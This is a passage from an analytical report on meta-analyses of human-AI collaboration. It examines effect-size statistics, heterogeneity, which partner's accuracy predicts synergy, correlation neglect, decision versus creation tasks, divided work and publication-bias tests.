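Because g divides a difference by the standard deviation across participants, a four-point loss is a g of −0.25 if that standard deviation is 16 points and −0.8 if it is 5.

Part of that spread has nothing to do with ability. Someone who answers only a few cases can easily score well above or below their true level, so short tests make people look more different than they are. If a person has the same chance p of being right on each of m cases, the variance of scores is roughly

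variance of scores = variance of ability + p(1 − p)/m

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of their reanalysis, reports that participants completed a median of 30 cases, and between 15 and 100 in the middle half of the conditions. The table applies the formula to a four-point loss, assuming people are right about 80% of the time and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points.

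| Cases per person | Standard deviation of scores | g for a four-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11.5 points | −0.35 |
| 30 | 8.8 points | −0.45 |
| 100 | 6.4 points | −0.62 |
| 500 | 5.3 points | −0.75 |

The loss in points is the same in every row, but by the usual convention the effect size is small to medium with 15 cases and nearly large with 500. The mix of participants can also change the effect size. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that some of the studies tested doctors, others crowdworkers and others students, which limits how well effect sizes can be compared. Similarly trained specialists will tend to have a smaller spread of scores than people recruited online, so the same loss in points will give a larger g.

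The AI's standard deviation is also a problem, because an AI that gives every participant the same answers has no spread between participants. In their supplement, Vaccaro and colleagues define it by the same formula as for people, so it measures how much the AI's average score varies from one participant's cases to the next. This is zero if all participants see the same cases. If they see different cases, it would be about 7 percentage points for an AI with 80% accuracy and 30 cases per participant.

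Setting the AI's standard deviation to zero would enlarge the losses in comparisons where the AI is the better partner. With equal numbers in each condition, it divides the pooled standard deviation by √2, which turns the three-point loss in this report's first example from −0.30 into −0.42. Gains and losses measured against people would stay the same, so the average would shift downwards.

The AI was the better partner for 249 of the 370 effect sizes, and the average synergy for those was −0.54. In the extreme case where all 249 were calculated with a standard deviation of zero for the AI, removing the distortion would shrink that average to about −0.38 and cut the overall loss roughly in half. The actual distortion is probably smaller, since it depends on how many experiments gave everyone the same cases. The supplement describes the calculation but gives no separate rule for an AI whose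 scores don't vary.

Standardizing can turn an average gain into an average loss, even though it cannot change the sign of any single experiment's result. Suppose one experiment finds a loss of 4 percentage points with a standard deviation of 5, and another finds a gain of 6 points with a standard deviation of 16. The average is a gain of 1 percentage point, but the average g is −0.21 because the loss is divided by a smaller standard deviation.

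This probably doesn't fully explain the negative sign. The early count used ratios of raw scores, without standard deviations, and still found an average of 0.96. Ratios, however, understate progress near the top of a scale. In one study of endoscopic images in that count, physicians alone detected 93% of the relevant cases, the AI 89% and the combination 96%. The ratio is only 1.03, yet the share of missed cases fell from 7% to 4%. When the researchers compared the odds of a correct answer instead, the ratio rose to 1.75. Using odds makes gains and losses look bigger but never changes which side did better, so the share of results above 1 stays the same. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear scale like this may suit tasks where scores are close to perfect.

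### How much each experiment counts

True effects vary so much across experiments that the random-effects model weights large and small ones almost equally. An experiment with 10 people in each condition has a sampling variance of about 0.2, and one with 200 has about 0.01. The model adds 1.19 to each for variation in true effects, which gives 1.39 and 1.20, so the small experiment gets about 86% as much weight as the large one.

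Experiments with many effect sizes do not dominate the pooled estimate either. Dividing the heterogeneity variance of 1.19 in proportion to the published I-squared figures gives about 0.90 between experiments and 0.29 within them. By a rough calculation that ignores shared control groups, an experiment with twelve effect sizes and 50 people per condition then gets only about a third more weight than a similar experiment with one effect size.

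The pooled estimate is therefore close to a simple average in which each experiment counts equally. Such an average describes fairly well how the typical experiment turned out. It gives no extra weight to common or important tasks, and a large, careful trial has little more influence than a small study. For the 2026 data, Vaccaro and colleagues also publish the unweighted mean and several other versions on the project's website, so readers can see how much the choice of weights matters.

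### The range of likely effects

For someone planning a new combination, the prediction interval matters more than the confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07. It combines the variance of the true effects with the squared standard error of the average, which is about 0.08²:

−0.23 ± 1.96 × √(1.19 + 0.08²)

The prediction interval runs from about −2.4 to +1.9 standard deviations, about thirteen times as wide as the confidence interval. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a new combination could plausibly score anywhere from 24 points below the better partner to 19 points above it.

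The average of −0.23 also gives a poor idea of the typical result. If true effects follow a bell curve, about 51% are losses of at least 0.2 and 35% are gains of at least 0.2. Only 14% lie in between, where the combination and the better partner perform about equally well. The average loss is small mostly because larger gains and losses cancel out.

These figures treat 1.19 as the total variance of the true effects, both within and between experiments. The published numbers fit that reading because, combined with the I-squared values, it implies a similar typical sampling variance, between 0.026 and 0.030, for all four comparisons (with the better partner, the person, the AI and the worse partner). The values should be similar because all four comparisons use the same experiments. If 1.19 covered only the differences between experiments, the implied values would vary more, from 0.037 to 0.058.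 The conclusion would hardly change, since the interval would run from −2.7 to +2.2, with 43% of effects above zero instead of 42%.

The bell curve is also an assumption. Of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy in decision tasks, 44% were positive, but this share is only a rough check on the curve because it counts every effect size equally, includes sampling error and leaves out creation tasks. It supports the estimate of how often combinations succeed more than the estimate of how extreme the results can be.

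The extreme values of g are somewhat doubtful, because part of the spread comes from measuring effects in standard deviations, which vary between experiments. If several experiments all found a four-point loss but their standard deviations ranged from 5 to 16 points, their values of g would range from −0.8 to −0.25. A meta-analysis would record those differences as heterogeneity. The real differences are clearly large too, since the combination's score in the early count ranged from 44% to 136% of the better partner's.

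Even when more is known about a setting, the range of possible effects remains wide. When Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed only the results where the AI was the better partner, the average loss was larger, at −0.53, but the variance was 1.25, no smaller than before. If the effects again follow a bell curve, about 32% of those combinations would still beat the AI. Even within one experiment, true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.54, because a different version of the assistant or a different measure of success can change the result considerably.

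For generative AI, the paper reports an I-squared of 93.8% for synergy but no tau-squared. If the typical sampling variance were the same as in 2024, tau-squared would be about 0.45, and about 30% of effects would be above zero. If the sampling variance were twice as large, the share would be 36%. In both cases, synergy would be less common than in the older data but still not rare.

### Using the average for one decision

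An average over such a spread is most useful to someone who makes many decisions, such as a research funder or a government department that plans to introduce AI assistance for dozens of tasks. The department can expect some combinations to do much better than others. If its tasks resembled those in the 2024 data, it could expect to perform about 0.23 standard deviations better per task, on average, by using the stronger partner for each one instead of a combination, provided it could identify that partner.

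A hospital choosing how to read one type of scan learns little from the pooled estimates. Based on the 2024 figures, the chance of synergy, meaning that a combination beats both partners, is about 42% before any local test. That is a reason not to assume synergy, but only a weak reason to reject a combination. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise caution that the heterogeneity limits what their pooled estimates imply for any particular application.

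Even a modest local test is far more informative than the published average. Suppose the hospital runs a pilot with 50 readers in each condition and finds a synergy of +0.3. The pilot's sampling variance is about 0.04, while the variance of true effects around the published average is 1.19. Weighting each source by its precision, as a meta-analysis does, gives the pilot about 97% of the weight and the published average about 3%, for a combined estimate of +0.28. With only 10 readers in each condition, the published average would still get only 14% of the weight.

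The pilot needs enough scans, because adding readers cannot correct for a set that is unrepresentative by chance. It also has to score the AI alone on the same scans, which most of the generative AI experiments did not do.

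## Why it matters which partner is more accurate alone

A pilot that scores each partner alone also shows which one is more accurate. In the 2024 data, which partner was more accurate alone separated gains from losses more clearly than any other feature of the experiments. Combinations beat the better partner by an average g of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.65) when that partner was the human, but fell short of it by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) when it was the AI.

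Both figures come from the same regression. Vaccaro and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each group after a referee for Nature Human Behaviour asked for a fuller breakdown.

| Better partner alone | Effect sizes | Human-AI synergy (g) | Human augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| AI | 249 | −0.53 | 0.73 |

The two figures in the top row match because both use the person as the baseline. The single regression gives 0.46 and 0.40 for that comparison, so 0.39 is probably the safer estimate of the gain.

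The overall average depends heavily on how often the AI alone was better than the human alone. This was the case for 67% of the effect sizes, and weighting the synergy estimates for the AI-better and human-better groups by group size gives −0.23, the published average. The same calculation would give about zero if the AI had been better for 42% of the effect sizes, and −0.44 if it had been better for 90%. The average therefore partly reflects which people and AI systems researchers chose to pair.

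AI assistance helped people more where the AI was better alone (0.73, against 0.39 where people were better), but not enough for them to match the AI. On average, those combinations closed a little under three-fifths of the gap between the person's score and the AI's. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination did worse than the better partner in 175 cases. It was less accurate than the AI alone in 150 of them, and in the other 25 it beat the AI but was less accurate than the people alone.

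### One simulated AI, three tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The experiment used the same interface, the same source of participants and an equally accurate AI for three tasks. Each participant labelled 30 cases. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 22 of the 30 (73%) were right, but told participants that the AI was 90% accurate.

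| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Classifying satellite images | About 90% | 73% | No significant change |

The results for reviews and birds fit the pattern in the meta-analysis. The results for satellite images don't, because people were much more accurate than the AI and still didn't gain significantly from its help. They were already 90% accurate alone, so they had few errors left to correct.

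The combined scores of 69% and 90% also seem to come from participants who were warned about likely AI errors. The AI made most of its errors on ten cases of two recognizable kinds, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Some participants saw only the AI's answers, while others also saw a warning on those ten cases, for example that the AI was right only 20% of the time on that type of case. Cabrera and colleagues report gains of about 14 points for reviews and 8 for birds with the warnings, which match the combined scores. Without warnings, the AI produced no significant overall gain on any task, though the experiment could have missed modest gains because each group had only about 25 people.

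The warnings gave participants enough information to beat the AI on the reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared would have got seven of the ten reviews with warnings right. Following the AI on the other 20 would have added 19 more, for 87% overall. But the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the ten reviews where they appeared. Participants gained mainly by following the AI more often on the other 20. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override an answer even when they knew it was probably wrong.

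When identifying birds, participants had relevant knowledge but needed prompting to use it. People without AI could tell two similar woodpeckers apart fairly well. Those who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse, while those who also saw the warning did about as well as people without AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. The woodpecker result fits this, since people can correct an error only if they know the right answer. But the pattern in the meta-analysis could arise without any difference in judgment.

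### Starting from one's own answer

Suppose a task has two possible answers, one partner is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, both will be right in 56 and both wrong in 6. They will disagree in the remaining 38, and the better partner will be right in 24 of those, or 63%. Always siding with the better partner gives 80 correct answers. To do better, whoever makes the final decision must choose correctly in more than 63% of the disagreements. Settling the disagreements by tossing a coin would give 75 correct answers, and settling them all correctly would give 94.

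The required percentage rises as the gap between the partners grows. If they are right 90% and 60% of the time, the better one is right in 86% of their disagreements. The percentage also rises if the partners tend to make the same mistakes. If the 80% and 70% partners were both wrong in 15 cases instead of 6, they would disagree in only 20, and the better one would be right in 15 (75%) of those.

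Now suppose the person starts from their own answer and changes it only when the AI's answer seems clearly better. Someone who never switches gets the same score as they would alone. That equals the better partner's score if the person is more accurate, but in this example it is 10 points lower if the AI is more accurate. The table shows the results if the person switches in half of the disagreements where the AI is right and a quarter of those where it is wrong.

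| Outcome in 100 cases | Person 80%, AI 70% | Person 70%, AI 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 |
| Only the person right | 24 | 14 |
| Only the AI right | 14 | 24 |
| Score if the person never switches | 80 | 70 |
| Score with selective switching | 81 | 78.5 |
| Compared with the better partner | +1 | −1.5 |
| Compared with the person alone | +1 | +8.5 |

The person judges disagreements equally well in both columns, but the combination beats both partners only when the person is more accurate than the AI. As in the meta-analysis, the AI helps the person more when it is the better partner, but the combination is then less accurate than the AI alone.

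The person in the right-hand column could avoid the loss by starting from the AI's answer. If they overrode it in half of the disagreements where it was wrong and a quarter of those where it was right, they would score 81, one point above the AI, without their judgment improving.

Average scores cannot show how much of the pattern comes from the answer people start with and how much from their ability to judge disagreements. These two causes have different remedies. If people start from the wrong answer, telling them which partner is usually right could help. Berger and colleagues point out that most participants had little chance to learn this for themselves. If people cannot judge disagreements, they need to know more about the task. Not everyone starts from their own view, especially in experiments that show the AI's answer first.

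### Averaging scores and averaging answers

A person who follows the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of which answer looks right, cannot produce synergy. If the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, following the AI in 60% of disagreements gives an accuracy of 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 80% = 76%. This is a weighted average of the two scores, so it cannot exceed the higher one. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that simple averaging cannot explain their results, because combinations beat both partners where people alone outperformed the AI alone.

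Averaging the partners' answers can give a more accurate estimate than either partner's alone, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If a person values a house $30,000 too low and an AI values it $40,000 too high, the average is only $5,000 too high.

A weaker partner can therefore still help. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* describes a statistical method that combines human and machine judgments according to how confident each is. The combined judgments outperformed either alone, even on tasks where the AI was already better. In nearly all the 2024 systems, a person made the final decision, and people may weigh the two answers less well than a formula does.

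### How strong the evidence for the split is

Vaccaro and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its test statistic was about 82, compared with about 8 for the difference between types of task. Experiments also divide naturally by which partner scored higher, so the researchers had little freedom to choose a grouping that suited them.

A more serious concern is that the same scores determine both which group a result falls into and the size of its synergy. The better partner's score tends to be slightly too high by luck, but this lowers synergy in both groups, so it cannot explain the gain where people were better. Luck could still exaggerate the loss where the AI was better. If the same participants work alone and with the AI, and happen to be unusually weak, they will score low in both conditions. The AI is then more likely to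 count as the better partner, and the combination is more likely to fall short of it. This matters mainly when the partners are closely matched, which most were not.

The gain of 0.39 may be too high for other reasons. It is also an estimate of human augmentation, and the augmentation results show signs of publication bias. Experimental design could inflate it too. Across all the 2024 data, augmentation was 0.74 when the same people worked with and without AI and 0.52 when separate groups did. If participants work alone first, practice may explain some of their improvement with the AI's help.

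Relative accuracy also varies with other features of the experiments. With numerical data, synergy was −1.08 (24 effect sizes), and the AI outperformed people by roughly 1.9 standard deviations. With images, synergy was 0.07 (164 effect sizes), and people and the AI performed nearly equally well. The large loss with numerical data might come from the AI's lead, or from something about numbers that makes it hard for people to add anything. Cabrera and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy constant across tasks, but the tasks differed in other ways besides how well people performed them.

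The 2026 update on generative AI confirms only part of the pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues found greater human augmentation where the AI was the better partner (p = 0.007), but the text of their paper gives no matching result for synergy. It says that combinations did not beat people by a wide margin where people were better. Augmentation and synergy are the same comparison in those cases, so the newer data support a clear gain there less strongly than the 2024 data did.

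### Two AI systems on the same questions

A better test would randomly assign people to a stronger or weaker AI for the same task. An experiment in ChatBench, a 2025 dataset, randomly assigned online workers to GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b for multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence level, saw the AI's response, and then gave a final answer.

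Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyzed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 of these workers. The workers were 61% accurate alone and 82% accurate with AI.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Difference | −3.3 points (p = 0.002) | +0.8 points (p = 0.55) |

With the stronger AI, workers did better overall but fell further short of the AI alone. This supports the idea that the AI's lead itself contributes to the shortfall. The evidence is slightly weaker than a full randomized comparison, because Kong and colleagues kept only cases where the AI recommended a definite answer. The Llama result also shows that workers don't always fall short of a better AI. Llama was about 17 points ahead of the unaided workers, but workers matched it once they had its help.

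Kong and colleagues found that workers trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence about a quarter of the weight an ideal decision-maker would. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. The researchers simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and scored 87.7%, which removed most of the loss but was still just below the score of GPT-4o alone.

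For Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. Trusting the AI more is therefore more useful when the AI is strong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Kong and colleagues also mathematically modeled another possible error, which they call correlation neglect. People make this error when they treat the AI's advice as independent evidence even though it is partly based on information they already have.

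Suppose a radiologist thinks cancer and no cancer are equally likely before looking at a scan. A shadow on the scan triples the odds of cancer, but something in the patient's history divides them by five. The combined odds of cancer are 3 to 5, so the radiologist should lean towards no cancer. An AI then flags the same shadow. If the radiologist counts it again, the odds become 9 to 5 in favour of cancer, although the flag added no new evidence.

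In the model, someone who weighs all the evidence correctly never does worse with the AI than either partner does alone, but someone who ignores the overlap can do worse. The table applies the researchers' formulas to a person who is right 70% of the time, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap.

| Share of the AI's evidence the person already has | AI accuracy at which the combination beats both partners |
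|---|---|
| 30% | Below 79% |
| 50% | Below 75% |
| 90% | Between 68% and 71% |

Above these ranges, the AI does better alone. In the last row, an AI that is less than 68% accurate makes the person less accurate than they would be alone. Trusting the AI less can protect against this because it gives the repeated evidence less weight.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier theoretical paper by the same group, concludes that as AI improves, the AI alone will eventually do better than the combination if people do not get better at using it.

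Double-counting was not the main problem in ChatBench. Kong and colleagues estimated that only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with the workers', and the data ruled out workers ignoring the overlap completely. The model behind the table also assumes two possible answers and a simple way of adding up evidence, so its ranges are illustrations, not predictions for real tasks.

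The study's press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, focuses on double-counting and says that with high overlap and strong correlation neglect, the team will do worse than either partner would alone. But in the phase diagram that Kong and colleagues derive for complete neglect, a combination that does worse than the person still does better than the AI.

There is some evidence of correlation neglect elsewhere. Alex Moehring, who co-authored an experiment with radiologists, told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's. Moehring suggests training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. In the model by Kong and colleagues, such training can make the combination more accurate even if the AI itself does not improve.

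## Decision tasks, creation tasks and divided work

The task partly determines which partner is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that human-AI combinations performed worse than the better partner on decision tasks. On creation tasks, which have open-ended answers, the average difference was above zero, favoring the combination.

| | Decision tasks | Creation tasks |
|---|---|---|
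| Effect sizes | 336 | 34 |
| Human-AI synergy (g) | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| Human augmentation (g) | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| AI augmentation (g) | 0.22 | 1.07 |

The difference in synergy between decision and creation tasks is statistically significant (p = 0.006). The estimated gain of 0.19 on creation tasks is not significant (p = 0.18), and its 95% confidence interval runs from a very small loss to a medium gain. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small number of creation results. They may be right, but a small sample is also a reason to doubt the estimate.

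Even if both averages are exactly right, the type of task only weakly predicts how a particular combination will perform. If true effects vary as much within each type as they do across all the data, about 57% of combinations would beat the better partner on creation tasks, compared with 40% on decision tasks.

### How others have described the creation result

The paper's abstract mentions "significantly greater gains" on creation tasks. "Significantly" refers to the comparison with decision tasks, which is easy to miss.

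MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the university's announcement, left out the comparison between decision and creation tasks. It said that collaborations on many creative tasks "were often better than the best of humans or AI working independently", and its first example was summarizing social media posts. But in the one summarizing experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe in their supplement, people working alone wrote better summaries than people who edited an AI's drafts. A later MIT Sloan article reflects the data more closely because it quotes the paper's comparison between the two types of task.

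*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, calls the creation results "unambiguously positive". It supports this with the "often better" line and with examples such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but gives no scores for the AI alone. It concludes that designers should shift from AI that helps make decisions to AI that helps people formulate ideas. The average gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, so it is weak support for that advice.

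### Two explanations for the difference

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes insight with routine. A good illustration needs an idea, which people may be better at supplying, and details, which an AI can fill in at least as well. A report likewise needs knowledge of the subject and a good deal of standard wording. The person and the AI can therefore contribute different things. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them.

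A simpler explanation is that the AI of 2020 to 2023 was worse at creating things than the people it worked with. On creation tasks, combinations beat the AI by 1.07 and the people by 0.52, so the people were roughly 0.55 ahead of the AI. On decision tasks, the same subtraction puts the AI about 0.43 ahead. Combinations tended to show gains when people were the better partner, so creation tasks could show a gain even if creative work itself doesn't favour collaboration.

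Relative accuracy could account for the whole difference between creation and decision tasks. Average synergy was 0.46 where people were the better partner and −0.54 where the AI was. If people were better in 73% of the creation results and 27% of the decision results, these averages would reproduce the 0.19 for creation and the −0.27 for decisions. People would then be better in about 115 of the 370 results, close to the actual 121.

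This calculation shows only that the simpler explanation is possible. The 2024 regressions tested one feature at a time, so they cannot separate task type from relative accuracy. A regression that included both would help, but perhaps not much, because if the shares above are right, the AI was the better partner for only about nine creation results, and only those could show whether creation tasks have an advantage apart from relative accuracy.

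Reviewers explain the 2024 study's results differently. Tong treats the type of task as the main factor, while Margondai and colleagues call relative capability the decisive moderator. The difference matters to a publisher deciding whether its writers should keep working with AI as the models improve. The combination should keep its advantage if creative work suits collaboration, but if the advantage came from the AI's weakness, it will shrink as the AI improves.

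Generative AI has since roughly caught up with people on creation tasks, according to the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues. If synergy depends only on the partners' relative accuracy, evenly matched partners should produce synergy of about zero on these tasks, halfway between 0.46 and −0.54. A clear gain would instead support the idea that creative work suits collaboration. The text of the 2026 paper gives no synergy estimate for creation tasks, so the question is still open.

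### Large differences among decision tasks

The 2024 average for decision tasks combines very different results. The last column below is human augmentation minus AI augmentation, a rough estimate of how much better the AI performed than people.

| Form of the answer | Effect sizes | Human-AI synergy (g) | AI's lead over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 24 | −0.81 (−1.20 to −0.43) | 1.7 |
| One of two options | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | 0.7 |
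| One of several categories | 180 | 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) | −0.2 |
| Open-ended (creation tasks) | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | −0.5 |

More than half of the decision results come from tasks with several categories, such as identifying a bird's species, and these show no average loss. Their average result is much closer to that of creation tasks than to that of yes-or-no questions. It is therefore too broad to say that combinations do worse on decisions.

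The order of the rows also fits the simpler explanation, because synergy falls as the AI's lead grows. But the number of options could matter independently of that lead. When a task has many possible answers, an AI can suggest one that the person had not considered but recognizes as correct, which can't happen when the only answers are yes and no.

The results follow a similar pattern when grouped by type of data. The combination's loss was largest for numerical data, where the AI was furthest ahead of people, and second largest for tasks that mixed several types of data (−0.55), where the AI led by about 0.9. For text (−0.17), video (−0.03) and images, people and the AI were within about 0.2 of each other, and none of the three average effects differs clearly from zero. The match is imperfect, since people were slightly ahead on text and the combination still did not show a gain.

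Human-AI combinations can outperform the better partner on numerical decisions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a stock management experiment in which a language model received a standard formula's recommendation and a person then acted on the model's output. The combination scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the language model with the formula and a person with the formula. The gain of about 10% was statistically significant (p = 0.0001). However, people in the "human-only" condition had the formula's help, so they were not working unaided.

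### Three early experiments with divided work

If creative work benefits when each partner does what it does best, decision tasks might too. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that many of the decision experiments would have had better results if the AI had done only the parts it was clearly better at. They found only three experiments, with four effect sizes, that assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

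| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing physical therapy patients | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarizing posts (score out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

In the first, by Lee and colleagues (2021), therapists looked at the AI's analysis of a patient and gave feedback on the features it used, the individual measurements behind an assessment. The AI then used this feedback to make the final assessment, whereas usually the AI supplies information and the person decides.

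For the image task, Hemmer and colleagues (2023) trained a model to classify images and to predict how a person would classify them. The model classified an image when it estimated that it was more likely than the person to be right, and sent the others to the person. In the summarizing experiment by Lai and colleagues (2022), the AI wrote a draft and the person edited it.

Average synergy across the four effect sizes was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the data are compatible with a substantial loss or a large gain. An average of four results can also be unstable. Synergy cannot exceed human augmentation in a single experiment, because the better partner is at least as good as the person. Yet the augmentation estimate here is lower than the synergy estimate, at 0.16, presumably because the two statistical models weight the four results differently.

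In two of the three experiments, the combination beat both partners even though the AI was better than the people, which usually meant a loss in the rest of the data. Nobody in these two experiments had to decide whether to accept a finished answer from the AI. The third experiment, on summarizing, was closest to the usual arrangement, since the AI produced a complete draft and the person had the final say. It ended in a loss even though it was a creation task and the people were the better partner, both of which went with gains elsewhere. Three experiments cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that how the work is arranged can outweigh both the type of task and which partner is better.

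### How sending cases to a person can produce a gain

Suppose an AI gets 57 of 60 easy images right but only 20 of 40 hard ones, for a total of 77. A person gets 70% right on both kinds, or 70 in total. If the AI keeps the easy images and the person takes the hard ones, they get 57 + 28 = 85 right, which is more than either would alone. The general formula is

gain over the AI = share of cases sent to the person × (person's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

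In the example, this is 0.4 × (70% − 50%), or 8 percentage points. A person who is worse overall can still improve the combined result if they are better on the cases they receive. The hard part is identifying those cases in advance.

If a system can hand over any number of cases, from none to all, the best possible division can never do worse on average than the better partner. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) used this principle in an experiment with 800 participants, who assigned patients to appointments in a fictional hospital. An algorithm placed the patients for whom its confidence was highest, and the participant had two minutes to place the rest.

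The combination did best, and outperformed either partner alone, when the algorithm placed 2 of the 20 patients and the person placed 18. The benefit seems to have come partly from reducing the participants' workload, because the most skilled 40% did best when they placed all 20 patients themselves. Participants also received more accurate information than the algorithm had about which appointments each patient was likely to attend. The experiment therefore shows that dividing the work can help when people know something the AI does not, but it does not show how often this happens.

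### Evidence from generative AI

In the 2026 update, division of labor was associated with higher synergy (p = 0.031) and higher human augmentation (p = 0.005). The synergy result is in the same direction as in the three early experiments.

This evidence is still weak because it comes from the update's exploratory, uncorrected tests. If Vaccaro and colleagues had tested ten unrelated features that made no difference to synergy, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 27%. The standard correction for even two tests would double the p-value to 0.062, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Their rules also allowed a category to include as few as two experiments. And researchers who divide the work may choose tasks that are easy to divide, so the tasks could explain the difference.

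In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested divided work directly and measured all three scores. The questions covered general knowledge, specialist knowledge, long texts and detecting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the people were more than 420 online workers without special expertise.

The researchers divided work between the model and people only on the 191 questions where the model was least confident, and used the model's own answer for the rest. The model broke each of these questions into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered them. It passed a subtask to people if its stated confidence was below 80%, which happened for about a fifth of the subtasks. It then combined all the answers into a final one.

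| | Accuracy on 952 test questions |
|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| Divided work, best version | 69.2% |

The gain of 0.3 percentage points amounts to about three questions, and the study was far too small to detect gains of this size. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gain.

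A larger improvement was possible, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. A system that always chose the correct answer when either gave one would have scored about 78%. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, because it was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at distinguishing them. The model in the earlier image experiment had learned to predict people's answers, whereas GPT-5-mini's stated confidence concerned only its own answer. This may be one reason the image experiment found a gain of nine points. Another is that the AI's lead over people was 8 points there, compared with 19 here.

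Among the questions where the model was least confident, breaking up the question raised accuracy by 25 points for those about long texts and by 10 points for factual questions that required a web search, but lowered it by 41.7 points for graduate-level science questions. These changes are very uncertain because each comes from no more than about 30 questions.

Accuracy did not change on the deception questions, and Xu and colleagues found a likely reason. Participants had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini created subtasks about the conversation's topic instead. For a conversation about gardening, the subtasks were about gardening, and none involved judging whether the AI was being deceptive, which was the part that people were needed for.

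Xu and colleagues also tried a more conventional form of help, showing people the model's two most likely answers with explanations. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Divided work did not show this imbalance. The researchers attribute the difference to participants answering the subtasks without seeing the model's answers, although elsewhere they write that participants did see them. If they did, something else must explain the difference, perhaps that the questions they had to judge were smaller.

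## Which experiments are run, published and counted

The estimates for divided work, like every other average in this literature, reflect only the experiments that researchers ran, journals published and meta-analysts counted. Publication bias distorts an average when studies with certain results are more likely to be published. For example, if journals tended to reject experiments in which the combination did badly, the published average would be too high.

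### Looking for missing experiments

The usual first check for bias is a funnel plot, which shows each effect size as a dot. The horizontal axis shows the effect and the vertical axis its standard error, with the most precise results at the top. Results from small experiments vary more by chance, so the dots spread out towards the bottom. Without bias, they should fall about evenly on either side of the average.

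Selective publication can remove studies from one side of a funnel plot. An experiment with about 22 people in each condition has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so its result is statistically significant only if g is about 0.6 or more. With 200 people in each condition, a g of 0.2 is enough. If journals accepted only significant gains, every small published experiment would show a large effect.

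Egger's test looks for this pattern by regressing effect size on standard error. The slope, β, is zero if the funnel is symmetrical and positive if less precise experiments report larger effects. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues also ran a rank correlation test, which checks whether effects and their sampling variances tend to rise together. In 2026 they added trim-and-fill, which estimates how many experiments are missing from one side of the plot.

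| Test | Human-AI synergy | Human augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Egger's test, 2024 | β = −0.67 (−2.39 to 1.04), p = 0.44 | β = 1.96 (0.76 to 3.16), p = 0.002 |
| Rank correlation, 2024 | 0.05, p = 0.12 | 0.19, p < 0.001 |
| Egger's test, 2026 | p = 0.098 | p < 0.001 |
| Trim-and-fill, 2026 | No missing experiments | No missing experiments |

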